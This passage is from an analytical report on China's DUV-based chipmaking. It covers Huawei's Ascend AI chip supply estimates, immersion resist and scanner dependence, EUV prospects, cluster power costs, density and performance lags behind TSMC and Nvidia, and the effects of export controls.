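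Huawei's roadmap will make the job harder because finer pitches require more accurate alignment. Its present chip has a pitch of 1.5 µm and allows an alignment error of 0.5 µm, a third of the pitch. If that ratio held, the allowed error would fall to 0.33 µm at the 1 µm pitch of its 2027 test chips and 0.24 µm at the planned 0.72 µm pitch. The European Union, which includes Austria, added immersion scanners to its common control list in 2025 and could add wafer bonders too. Huawei therefore has good reason to qualify Chinese machines before it depends on the finer pitches.

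### The thin supply of immersion resist

Chinese companies hold less than 1% of the market for immersion resist, according to Luke James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The rest comes from abroad, mainly Japan. A domestic scanner wouldn't remove this dependence, because it needs the same kind of resist as ASML's scanners.

A factory needs only small quantities of photoresist. If each coat uses 1.5 ml, 43 immersion exposures on each of 10,000 wafers a month take about 650 litres. A modest refrigerated room could hold several months' supply, but resist slowly changes with age and would eventually expire.

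Replacing the resist is hard because a small chemical difference can change line width and roughness. Immersion resist also has to stay stable in contact with water and not release chemicals that could damage the lens. A new supplier has to deliver the same purity in every batch, and the factory has to retune exposure and etching for each layer that uses the new resist. It would make sense to start with the looser layers, where small variations do less harm.

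The 1% share measures how much resist chipmakers now buy from Chinese suppliers, not how much those suppliers could produce in an emergency. Chipmakers have little reason to risk a new resist while the old one is available. But a supplier with almost no customers gets little feedback on how its resist behaves in volume production, so a sudden cut in foreign supplies would probably hurt yields within months.

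### China's EUV prototype

Immersion scanners from Shanghai would give China more DUV capacity, but only an EUV machine would remove most of the repeated exposures. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for the first working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In July 2026, The Straits Times still described the machine as years from production.

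A slow EUV prototype could print a few test chips but would be almost useless for volume production. Suppose EUV replaces all the multi-patterning in the exposure table, so that each wafer needs ten EUV exposures. A modern ASML machine can expose roughly 160 wafers an hour at 80% uptime, so a factory would need 1.1 machines to make 10,000 wafers a month. At ten wafers an hour and 50% uptime, it would need 28.

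ASML took 13 years to turn a working EUV prototype into a commercial product, according to the Takshashila Institution. China can learn from ASML's published work and from engineers who have worked on EUV machines, but it also has to replace ASML's suppliers.

In September 2026 François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at UBS, wrote that Chinese companies "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004". The Tom's Hardware headline applies this to EUV, but the article refers to lithography machines in general. ASML was developing immersion scanners in 2004, so the comparison fits Aishengna's machines better than the EUV prototype and gives little basis for estimating when a Chinese EUV scanner might be ready.

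Access to an ASML machine could shorten the work. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that U.S. commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in June 2026 that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied the claim, and the U.S. government has not published evidence for it. In 2019, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first planned EUV sale to China.

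Huawei says it doesn't yet have access to EUV machines. Yu Chengdong (also known as Richard Yu), the head of its device business, acknowledged in October 2026 that China still relies on DUV while researchers develop EUV machines. According to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026), he also called EUV essential for advanced chips and presented LogicFolding as a way to compensate. The alternating wire widths in the Kirin 9030's finest metal layer support his account, since a single EUV exposure would not usually produce them. This physical evidence is useful because a company might not disclose an EUV line.

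## Estimating how many AI chips the DUV route can supply

SMIC doesn't publish how many AI dies it makes or how many of them work, so analysts estimate supply either from its wafer capacity or from the number of processors that sellers ship. For 2025, published figures for Huawei alone range from 200,000 processors to more than 800,000.

### From wafers to finished processors

The calculation starts with the number of processors that the supply of logic dies allows:

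logic limit = wafers a month × 12 × share for AI × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / dies per processor

Memory supply sets a second limit on the number of processors, and packaging capacity can set a third. Output is the lowest of these limits, and multiplying it by the performance of each processor gives the total computing power.

The number of dies per wafer is lower than the ratio of the areas, because dies at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A is:

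dies per wafer = π × d² / (4 × A) − π × d / √(2 × A)

For the 400 mm² compute dies in Huawei's Ascend 950, this gives 177 − 33, or about 143.

An analyst also has to match wafers to the year in which the processors are finished. SMIC's production time is about eight months, so the processors that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026. A production line that opened in the summer of 2026 adds almost no processors until 2027. TSMC needs only about three months for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

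### How many advanced wafers China makes

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. But two people quoted in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* said the whole country made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably a month. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) dates that report to February 2026. Output lagging behind installed capacity may explain part of the gap, since a new line can take many months to fill.

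The same sources said China wants to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and one of them mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. At the earlier estimate of 4.1 immersion scanners for every 10,000 wafers a month, the first target would take about 41 scanners, which China could probably get by moving machines from other products. Both targets together would take about 246. Shanghai Aishengna plans to build only about 25 by the end of 2027, so the 2030 target looks out of reach unless ASML can keep selling to China in large numbers.

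Companies other than SMIC are also preparing to make advanced chips with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali (HLMC), part of the Hua Hong group, on government orders. The licence saves Hua Hong years of development, but Hua Hong still needs scanners and has to raise its own yield. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these could together make more than SMIC. As these lines open, an estimate based on SMIC alone will become less reliable, and so will export controls that name individual factories.

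AI chips have to share the advanced wafers with phone chips. At 0.14 defects per cm², for example, making 40 million phone chips of 1.4 cm² a year would use about 9,000 wafers a month. Huawei also competes with other AI chip designers for these wafers. Cambricon, one of the largest, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 on SMIC's N+2 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

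### A worked example for 2026

The example treats every Ascend processor as a 950 with two 400 mm² dies. The wafer figures range from KrASIA's number to SemiAnalysis's figure for capacity at the end of 2025. The reported yields of 20%, 40% and 60% for larger Ascend dies imply the defect densities used here. The shares of wafers are assumptions. Epoch AI uses a packaging yield of 80%, and the low and high cases here use 70% and 90%.

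| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Share for Ascend dies | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Ascend wafers a year | 36,000 | 90,000 | 216,000 |
| Defects per cm² | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Die yield | 38% | 57% | 73% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Processors the logic allows | 0.69 million | 2.9 million | 10.1 million |
| Processors the memory allows | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 2.25 million |
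| **Finished processors** | **0.69 million** | **1.5 million** | **2.25 million** |
| Computing power in H100 equivalents | 0.35 million | 0.76 million | 1.14 million |

In the middle case, SMIC starts 90,000 Ascend wafers a year (30,000 × 12 × 25%), which hold 12.9 million dies. Of these, 7.4 million (57%) work. They make 3.7 million pairs, of which 2.9 million survive packaging.

The memory limits build on Epoch AI's estimates. In the low case, Huawei has only Chinese memory, enough for 750,000 950PRs with phone-type memory and 240,000 950DTs with HBM. The middle case adds 510,000 processors that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The high case assumes Huawei can also get enough phone-type memory to double the number of 950PRs.

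An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100 equivalents by dividing its 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, so a 950 counts as about 0.5.

### Which input moves the answer most

The next table varies one input at a time, from its low to its high value, and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Processors the logic allows | Finished processors |
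|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 2.0 to 4.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Share for Ascend dies | 1.8 to 4.7 million | 1.5 million |
| Die yield | 2.0 to 3.7 million | 1.5 million |
| Packaging yield | 2.6 to 3.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Memory supply | 2.9 million | 1.0 to 2.25 million |

Memory supply is the only input that changes the result. In the middle case, about 3,800 wafers a month would yield enough Ascend dies to use all the available memory, and any further dies would have to be stored. If memory were unlimited, the share of wafers given to Ascend would have the largest effect. SMIC, Huawei and the government decide that share, so it could change much faster than yield or capacity.

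Logic can still become the limit if several inputs are poor at once, as in the low case, or if N+3 yields are much worse than those reported for N+2. In the middle case, this happens once die yield falls below 29%, which corresponds to a defect density above 0.31 per cm². This is a real possibility because the 950 uses N+3, whereas TrendForce describes N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process.

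### Published estimates for 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a U.S. under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; also reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). He did not explain how he reached this estimate, and he warned lawmakers not to take comfort in it.

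Later figures are about four times as high. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascends by modelling the supply of dies and memory. After the year had ended, the market research firm IDC put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000 cards, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* gives IDC's total for all Chinese vendors as 1.65 million of the about 4 million cards sold in China.

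McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses two scenarios instead of a forecast. The median scenario follows the high end of the public estimates at the time, and the aggressive scenario doubles it. For 2026, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports Huawei's production plan, citing people familiar with the company, and DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* gives an estimate for all Chinese vendors.

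| Year | Source | Number | What it covers | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler (Bloomberg Law) | up to 200,000 | Huawei's capacity, official assessment | about 1% |
| 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 or 800,000 | Huawei, two scenarios | 2.5% or 5% |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Huawei, model of dies and memory | about 4.5% |
| 2025 | IDC (The Decoder) | 812,000 | Huawei, cards shipped | up to 5% |
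| 2025 | IDC (Khaleej Times) | 1.65 million | All Chinese vendors, cards shipped | up to 10% |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | Huawei, 910Cs with CXMT's HBM only | about 1% |
| 2026 | Gulf News | up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plan, from unnamed sources | about 3% |
| 2026 | McGuire | 1 or 2 million | Huawei, two scenarios | 3% or 6% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Huawei, model of each memory source | 3.8% |
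| 2026 | DIGITIMES | 2.12 million | All Chinese vendors, high-end chips | about 5% |

The 2025 shares are scaled from McGuire's calculation that 800,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal about 5% of Nvidia's output. The upper limits assume that every card matches a 910C, which overstates the performance of smaller vendors' cards. The 2026 shares use Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. A 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100, and each of the DIGITIMES chips counts as much as Epoch AI's average Ascend. McGuire's own 2026 shares are lower, at 4% in the aggressive scenario, because he assumes Nvidia will produce more.

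On the same basis, the worked example gives 1.5%, 3.3% and 4.9%. The middle case has as many processors as Epoch AI's estimate but less computing power, because Epoch AI's mix includes 430,000 of the more powerful 910Cs.

These shares are all based on peak speed. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers found that a 910C does about 60% of an H100's work in practice. If the whole Ascend line fell short by as much, Epoch AI's 3.8% would be closer to 3%.

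### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about where the dies came from. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through a front company. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000 Ascends includes 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, so the total required was about 1.46 million dies. The TSMC stock could have covered all of them, even after Huawei's shipments in 2024. Kessler's number could therefore be roughly right for what China could make by itself, while IDC's is right for what Huawei sold. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues disagree. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1.5 million Ascends, though many of these would lack memory.

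Revenue provides a rough check on these counts. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, and it expected about $12 billion in 2026 from orders already received, according to a Financial Times report covered by Arámburo for Reuters. The 2025 revenue implies an average price of about $9,200 if Huawei sold 812,000 processors, or $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The higher count is much more believable as a sales figure, because $37,500 is close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far faster B300. For 2026, $12 billion divided by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million processors is $8,000 each, which suggests that Huawei will either earn more than it expected in May or ship fewer processors than Epoch AI estimates.

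The 2026 estimates differ mainly in which processors they count. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. Epoch AI's total is much higher because it also includes the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, and processors with foreign memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed phone-type memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The lower number is therefore more relevant to a buyer who needs processors for training, while one who mainly needs to process prompts can also count the 950PRs.

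Another error is confusing dies with processors. Huawei's reported plan for 1.6 million dies includes 600,000 910Cs, which use two dies each, or 1.2 million in total. The remaining 400,000 dies could make at most 400,000 single-die processors, so the plan amounts to a million processors or fewer. Writers can also attach an estimate to the wrong year. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues give nearly the same range for 2026 and a much higher number for 2025.

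The investment firm Bernstein is far more optimistic about supply, but it measures the market in money. Its *中国AI芯片大报告* projects that Chinese chips' share of the home market will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. It names foundry and advanced packaging capacity as the probable bottlenecks in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues name HBM. According to AIgazine's *China AI Chip Market*, a weak second-hand source, Bernstein puts local production at $16 billion in 2025, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, compared with demand of $88 billion in 2028. Revenue can grow faster than computing power, as Huawei's price rises for the 950DT show. Even if supply exceeded demand in dollars, Chinese AI companies could still have far less computing power than their American rivals.

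### Connecting more processors

Huawei compensates for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Software divides a large AI model among the processors, each of which computes its part and sends its results to the others before the next step begins. The cluster's useful speed is the number of processors multiplied by the speed of each and by the share of time they spend computing instead of waiting for data. Adding processors tends to lower that share.

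Huawei's Unified Bus is meant to limit the waiting. Large systems usually run several networks with different protocols, and translating between them takes time, so Unified Bus uses one protocol for processors, memory and other devices. Huawei calls it a "memory-semantic" fabric, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. The term means that a processor can read another's memory much as it reads its own, without first packing the data into a message.

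The delay of about 100 ns claimed for Unified Bus can't apply to a whole cluster. Light travels only about 20 metres through optical fibre in that time, and switches add further delay. The 910C measurements described earlier showed delays of 200 ns between two dies in the same package and 2,100 ns between servers. The 100 ns figure could describe one short link or one switch, so a buyer should ask how long a program waits to read data from the far end of the cluster.

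Bandwidth figures need the same care. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72 both let all their processors communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 processors, which is too many for such a network. According to Epoch AI, it has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 processors in each rack. Each processor can send 1 TB/s into the network, but traffic to a distant pod shares links with traffic from other processors and may slow down.

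This arrangement suits models made of many experts. Such a model sends each token to only a few experts, so Huawei can spread the experts over hundreds of processors and keep the busiest exchanges within a rack. The extra processors help much less with workloads that need constant exchanges across the whole system. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend processors, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

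### What a cluster costs in electricity

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 300 PFLOPS | about 180 PFLOPS |
| Network bandwidth per processor, one direction | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Electricity | about 560 kW | about 140 kW |
| Electricity per PFLOPS | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

This estimate assumes that Nvidia's system uses 140 kW and Huawei's CloudMatrix uses four times as much, or 1.5 kW per processor including its share of the network. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI* says CloudMatrix uses four times as much power "for the same level of throughput". Taken literally, this would put the whole system at about 930 kW, or 2.4 kW per processor, because CloudMatrix's peak speed is 1.7 times that of Nvidia's system. A fourfold difference between the complete systems is more plausible, and it means Huawei needs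 about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same peak arithmetic. Huawei's lead in total speed is also fragile, since it disappears if its processors spend only 60% as much of their time computing as Nvidia's do.

A CloudMatrix system draws about 330 kW more than Nvidia hardware with the same peak speed. Over five years, the extra electricity costs about $0.7 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2.1 million at 15 cents. If the 384 processors cost $10,000 each, or $3.8 million in total, the extra cost at the lower rate is tolerable for a buyer who can't get Nvidia's chips, but at the higher rate it adds more than half to the price of the processors.

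The supply of power can matter more than its price. A site with a 100 MW connection could run about 54,000 PFLOPS of CloudMatrix systems or 129,000 PFLOPS of Nvidia systems. Semiconductor Engineering therefore expects CloudMatrix to be useful in China, where power is cheap and plentiful, and possibly in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if Nvidia's processors are scarce there. It sees no market for CloudMatrix in the United States and Europe, where data centres struggle to get enough power.

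Cheap electricity doesn't make up for a shortage of processors. At 1.5 kW each, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would draw about 2.2 GW, which China can supply, but they would fill only about 180 SuperPoDs. Chang, of the German think tank MERICS, notes that Huawei needs more chips because it relies on networked systems, while all Chinese AI chip companies depend on SMIC's limited capacity. McGuire calculates that even in his aggressive scenario, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, or fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 rack-scale systems.

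## Judging how quickly the hardware gap could close

Epoch AI puts Huawei's AI chips three to four years behind Nvidia's in speed, and Huawei's 2026 supply of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. China also trails in how densely SMIC can pack transistors, and its factories depend on foreign machines. A forecast that China will catch up by a certain year is hard to judge unless it is clear which of these gaps it refers to.

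| Gap | How to count the lag in years | Size of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | From TSMC's first volume production at a given density to SMIC's | About 5 years in late 2025 |
| Speed or efficiency of one chip | From the leader's first chip with a given speed, or speed per watt, to Huawei's | 3 to 4 years for AI chips, over 5 for CPU cores |
| Total computing power | From the year the leader shipped a given amount to the year Huawei does | Probably over 4 years in 2030 |
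| Independence from foreign tools | From the first volume production on a foreign machine to the first on a Chinese equivalent | About 17 years for 7 nm-capable scanners, if they arrive in 2035 |

### The density lag

SMIC's N+3 process reached the market in late 2025. TSMC's N6, which has nearly the same density, entered volume production in late 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind. The hypothetical N+4 process would match TSMC's N5, which entered volume production slightly earlier in 2020.

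| SMIC process | Year | TSMC process of similar density | Year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 2023 | N7 | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | 2025 | N6 | 2020 | 5 years |
| N+4, if it arrives in 2027 | 2027 | N5 | 2020 | 7 years |
| N+4, if it arrives in 2028 | 2028 | N5 | 2020 | 8 years |
| N+4, if it arrives in 2029 | 2029 | N5 | 2020 | 9 years |

SMIC's lag behind TSMC grows on all three dates, because SMIC would have had to ship N+4 in 2025 to keep it at five years. TSMC was already producing the denser N5 when it launched N6. Moving from N6's density to N5's would therefore let SMIC fit about a fifth more transistors into the same area, but each year it spent developing N+4 would add a year to the lag. A lag of eight or nine years is more likely than seven, because N+3 reached the market about two years after N+2 and Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to N+4 to take longer.

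The ratio between TSMC's and SMIC's transistor densities changes much less. Nvidia's Rubin processors use TSMC's N3P process, which has about 224 million transistors per mm², twice as many as SMIC's N+3. In 2028, Nvidia's Feynman generation is expected to use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class A16 process. Epoch AI's figures imply a little over 250 million transistors per mm² for each layer, or 1.8 times the density of SMIC's N+4. TSMC gained about 60% in density between N5 and N3P but would gain only a little over 10% between N3P and A16. Because TSMC's progress has slowed, SMIC can fall further behind in years without falling further behind in relative density.

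A third way to measure the gap is to count process generations. TechInsights expected the gap to reach at least three generations once TSMC, Samsung and Intel offered 2 nm processes. That assessment concerned a Huawei laptop chip made on N+2, and N+3 has since narrowed the gap by part of a generation.

Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China is advancing but not closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. The dates in the table support their conclusion.

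### The lag of a single chip

Bernstein estimated that the Kirin 9050 Pro is about three years behind Apple's phone chips, compared with about four years for the previous generation, IT之家 reported in October 2026. Bernstein called the chip an underrated breakthrough but expects yield and heat to remain problems in mass production.

Other measurements of the previous chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, put it three to five years behind, depending on the test. Ahmad and Wagner found that it performed like Android flagships from three years earlier. In one graphics test it slightly beat Apple's A16, from 2022, which also suggests a three-year lag. But its fastest CPU core was slower than the one in Apple's M1, from 2020, a five-year lag.

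Stacking probably hasn't closed the CPU gap. The M1's core was 57% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro's on integer work. The Kirin 9050 Pro's clock is 13% faster than the 9030 Pro's, and Huawei's power tests suggest it does about 10% more work per cycle. Together these gains would make its core about 24% faster (1.13 × 1.10), still leaving the M1's about 26% ahead. Bernstein must therefore have based its three-year figure partly on graphics, AI or efficiency, where Huawei has improved more.

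Epoch AI estimates the lag in AI chips by comparing an Nvidia processor's release date with that of the first Ascend to come close to its performance. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should approach the peak speed of the B200, which came out in late 2024, so the lag would be four years. The lag would be similar for the Ascend 960DT. If it arrives in early 2027 with twice the 950's speed, it will match the 8-bit performance of the H100, which came out in late 2022.

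The lag is much shorter when measured by memory bandwidth. The 960DT, due a little over two years after the B200, is planned to reach 9.6 TB/s, compared with the B200's 8 TB/s. The higher bandwidth would help most with generating text.

The lag in years can hold steady while the performance ratio changes. Epoch AI expects the gap to grow from 6.75 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, when it compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. Rubin would be only about nine times as fast as a 960DT that is twice as fast as the 950. The 960DT's earlier launch date would halve the 2027 gap if Huawei can make the chip in volume.

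Price can widen the gap for buyers even when the chips stay the same. Epoch AI assumed a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would give them the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the late-2026 price of about $37,000 for a 950DT card, Huawei's buyers get about half as much bandwidth and less than a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's buyers.

### The lag in total computing power

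Total output combines the speed of each chip with the number made, so it is the hardest of the four gaps to close. Epoch AI tested an optimistic case in which China is processing 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million, so even in this case Huawei would be more than four years behind.

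If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to ship about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, but 3.2% as much memory bandwidth.

AI companies also keep using processors for several years, so the total in use would lag even after annual production caught up. A company that wants to train a very large model would care more about this total than about the speed of the newest chip.

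### When China could make its own scanners

The most detailed public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. It covers two milestones: the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips, and that of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. A prototype, or a scanner that can only make 28 nm chips, doesn't count.

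The researchers used ASML's history in two ways. They first measured how long the whole industry took to get from the first DUV research machine, in 1988, to the start of TSMC's 7 nm production, in 2018. Adding those 30 years to 2002, when China's SMEE was founded, gives 2032 for the first milestone. Starting instead from each company's first commercial machine with an older type of DUV laser (1991 for ASML, 2011 for SMEE) gives 2038.

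They then judged China's best machine, a 28 nm prototype that Yuliangsheng built in 2025, to be roughly level with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a scanner suited to 7 nm in 2015, eight years after 2007, and TSMC used such scanners for 7 nm production in 2018, 11 years after 2007. At the same pace, China would reach those two stages in 2033 and 2036.

| Method | 7 nm-capable immersion DUV | 5 nm-capable EUV |
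|---|---|---|
| Length of the industry's development | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Closest ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

ASML is almost the only precedent, so these ranges leave out much of the uncertainty. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can take imported machines apart. It also has generous state funding, and AI could speed up simulation and software. But its suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals have less experience than ASML's did, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to test inferior scanners on their production lines.

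News came in July 2026, within weeks of the forecast, that Shanghai Aishengna had begun producing immersion scanners. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* presents this as contradicting the forecast, but the article's headline misstates the forecast, whose range begins in 2032. The researchers had already allowed for a Chinese scanner in mass production "as early as 2027", the target reported for Yuliangsheng. They expected that machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which shipped in 2009. According to Tom's Hardware, the scanner ASML later developed for 7 nm and 5 nm chips is generations ahead of the NXT:1950i.

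The forecast's second method can show how much the news should change the date:

| ASML equivalent of China's best scanner | Starting year in China | Large-scale 7 nm use |
|---|---|---|
| Machines of 2007, the original assumption | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| NXT:1950i of 2009 | 2026 | 2032–2035 |
| Machines of 2004 | 2026 | 2037–2040 |

If Aishengna's scanner is as good as the NXT:1950i, the news moves the forecast date one year earlier. The comparison by the bank UBS, used in the last row, would move it four years later. Only results from a factory can show which comparison is right.

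July's news suggests that Chinese chipmakers are now willing to try domestic immersion scanners in their factories. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run one, but according to DIGITIMES, factories were testing five in 2026. The news doesn't show that the scanners can make 7 nm chips or that Aishengna can build them in quantity. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. Aishengna's planned five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027 would be about 4% and 12% of ASML's output, if that output rises with capacity.

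A Chinese scanner alone also wouldn't make a factory independent. Each scanner works alongside a track, a machine that coats the wafer with resist, bakes it and develops the pattern. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the track market in 2022, according to James, and China's Kingsemi has reached only the 28 nm class. The most advanced Chinese laser of the type these scanners need is a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm machines. Aishengna's scanners reportedly contain some critical Japanese parts, and late deliveries from suppliers have limited this year's output.

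Other forecasts sound more optimistic partly because they use easier milestones. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects China to be producing immersion scanners in high volume by 2028 to 2031, but no EUV machines within a decade. UBS bases this partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, which are better evidence of effort than of performance. A factory could use hundreds of these scanners to make 28 nm chips before any were accurate enough for 7 nm, so UBS and the AI Futures Project could both be right.

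In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. An EUV machine could meet that prediction and still be years from commercial use, since ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

Chinese insiders also seem to have modest expectations for 2030. For the five-year plan ending that year, leading academics and executives from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC proposed goals that included stable 14 nm production and only a trial line for 7 nm with fully domestic equipment. This fits large-scale use in the early 2030s, near the start of the AI Futures Project's range.

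Claims about single machines have been a poor guide so far. In 2023, a shareholder of SMEE announced a 28 nm scanner and then deleted the post. According to reports in March 2025, Huawei would start EUV trial production that year and mass production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware noted that no primary source had confirmed this. Large repeat orders from SMIC for its 7 nm-class lines before 2030 would be strong evidence that the forecast date is too late.

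### Why stacking helps only while rivals stay flat

Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to have its own 1.4 nm-class process in production by 2029. Huawei's target is a footprint density, which counts the transistors in all stacked layers together. On that measure, its lag would shrink from five years to two. The target equals about 295 million transistors per mm² by the usual industry formula, or 147 million per layer if the chip has two layers. The per-layer figure is little more than TSMC's N5 offered 11 years before Huawei's target date.

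Stacking multiplies density by the number of layers for everyone who uses it:

density gap = (rival's layers × rival's density) / (Huawei's layers × SMIC's density)

| Case | Huawei, million/mm² | Rival, million/mm² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stacks | 113 (N+3) | 224 (N3P) | 2.0 times |
| Only Huawei stacks | 227 (two layers of N+3) | 224 (N3P) | None |
| Both stack two layers | 227 (two layers of N+3) | 460 (AMD's MI450X) | 2.0 times |

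When both sides use two layers of logic, the original gap returns. AMD's MI450X already combines two layers, so the middle row describes a short-lived advantage at best. Futurum's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel*, an analysis written with AI assistance, reports that TSMC bonds chips this way in high volume and that Intel is starting to do so.

For AI processors, the timing is even less favourable to Huawei. Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly have stacked logic in 2028, while the first folded Ascend is due in 2030. During those two years, Nvidia would have over 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, compared with 138 million for a flat Ascend made on N+4. The density gap would widen from about two times to nearly four before Huawei's own stacking could bring it back to about two.

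Huawei may still lead in how finely it bonds the layers. Futurum says Huawei's 1.5 µm pitch, if accurate, is finer than anything TSMC or Intel has demonstrated in volume production. But a finer pitch doesn't add transistors. Huawei has also shown it only on a phone chip of its own design, while TSMC has to serve dozens of customers.

### What export controls achieved

The best evidence that controls slowed China comes from Huawei's phone chips. Huawei and Apple were among the first companies to use TSMC's N5 process, but Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020. The Kirin 9030, which Huawei launched five years later, uses an SMIC process that is 18% less dense than N5. This comparison mainly shows how far losing TSMC set Huawei back, since nobody knows how well SMIC would have done with EUV machines.

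Manufacturing evidence relates more directly to the lack of EUV. James cites a comparison in which a DUV-only 7 nm process needs about 19 masks for spacer patterning up to the second metal layer, while TSMC's first EUV process needs about 10. He also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has about 0.14 defects per cm², around twice the defect density of TSMC's N5 and N6. Epoch AI concludes that the controls made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete, but did not stop it.

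The best evidence for faster substitution is that Chinese factories are buying more Chinese equipment. Before the United States restricted its purchases in 2022, the memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers. It is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. The AI Futures Project reports very strong sales for Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines, which it attributes to export controls. Chipmakers that once had no reason to risk using unproven machines now help the manufacturers improve them. According to American Affairs, much of the pressure to use domestic tools now comes from competition with the United States in AI.

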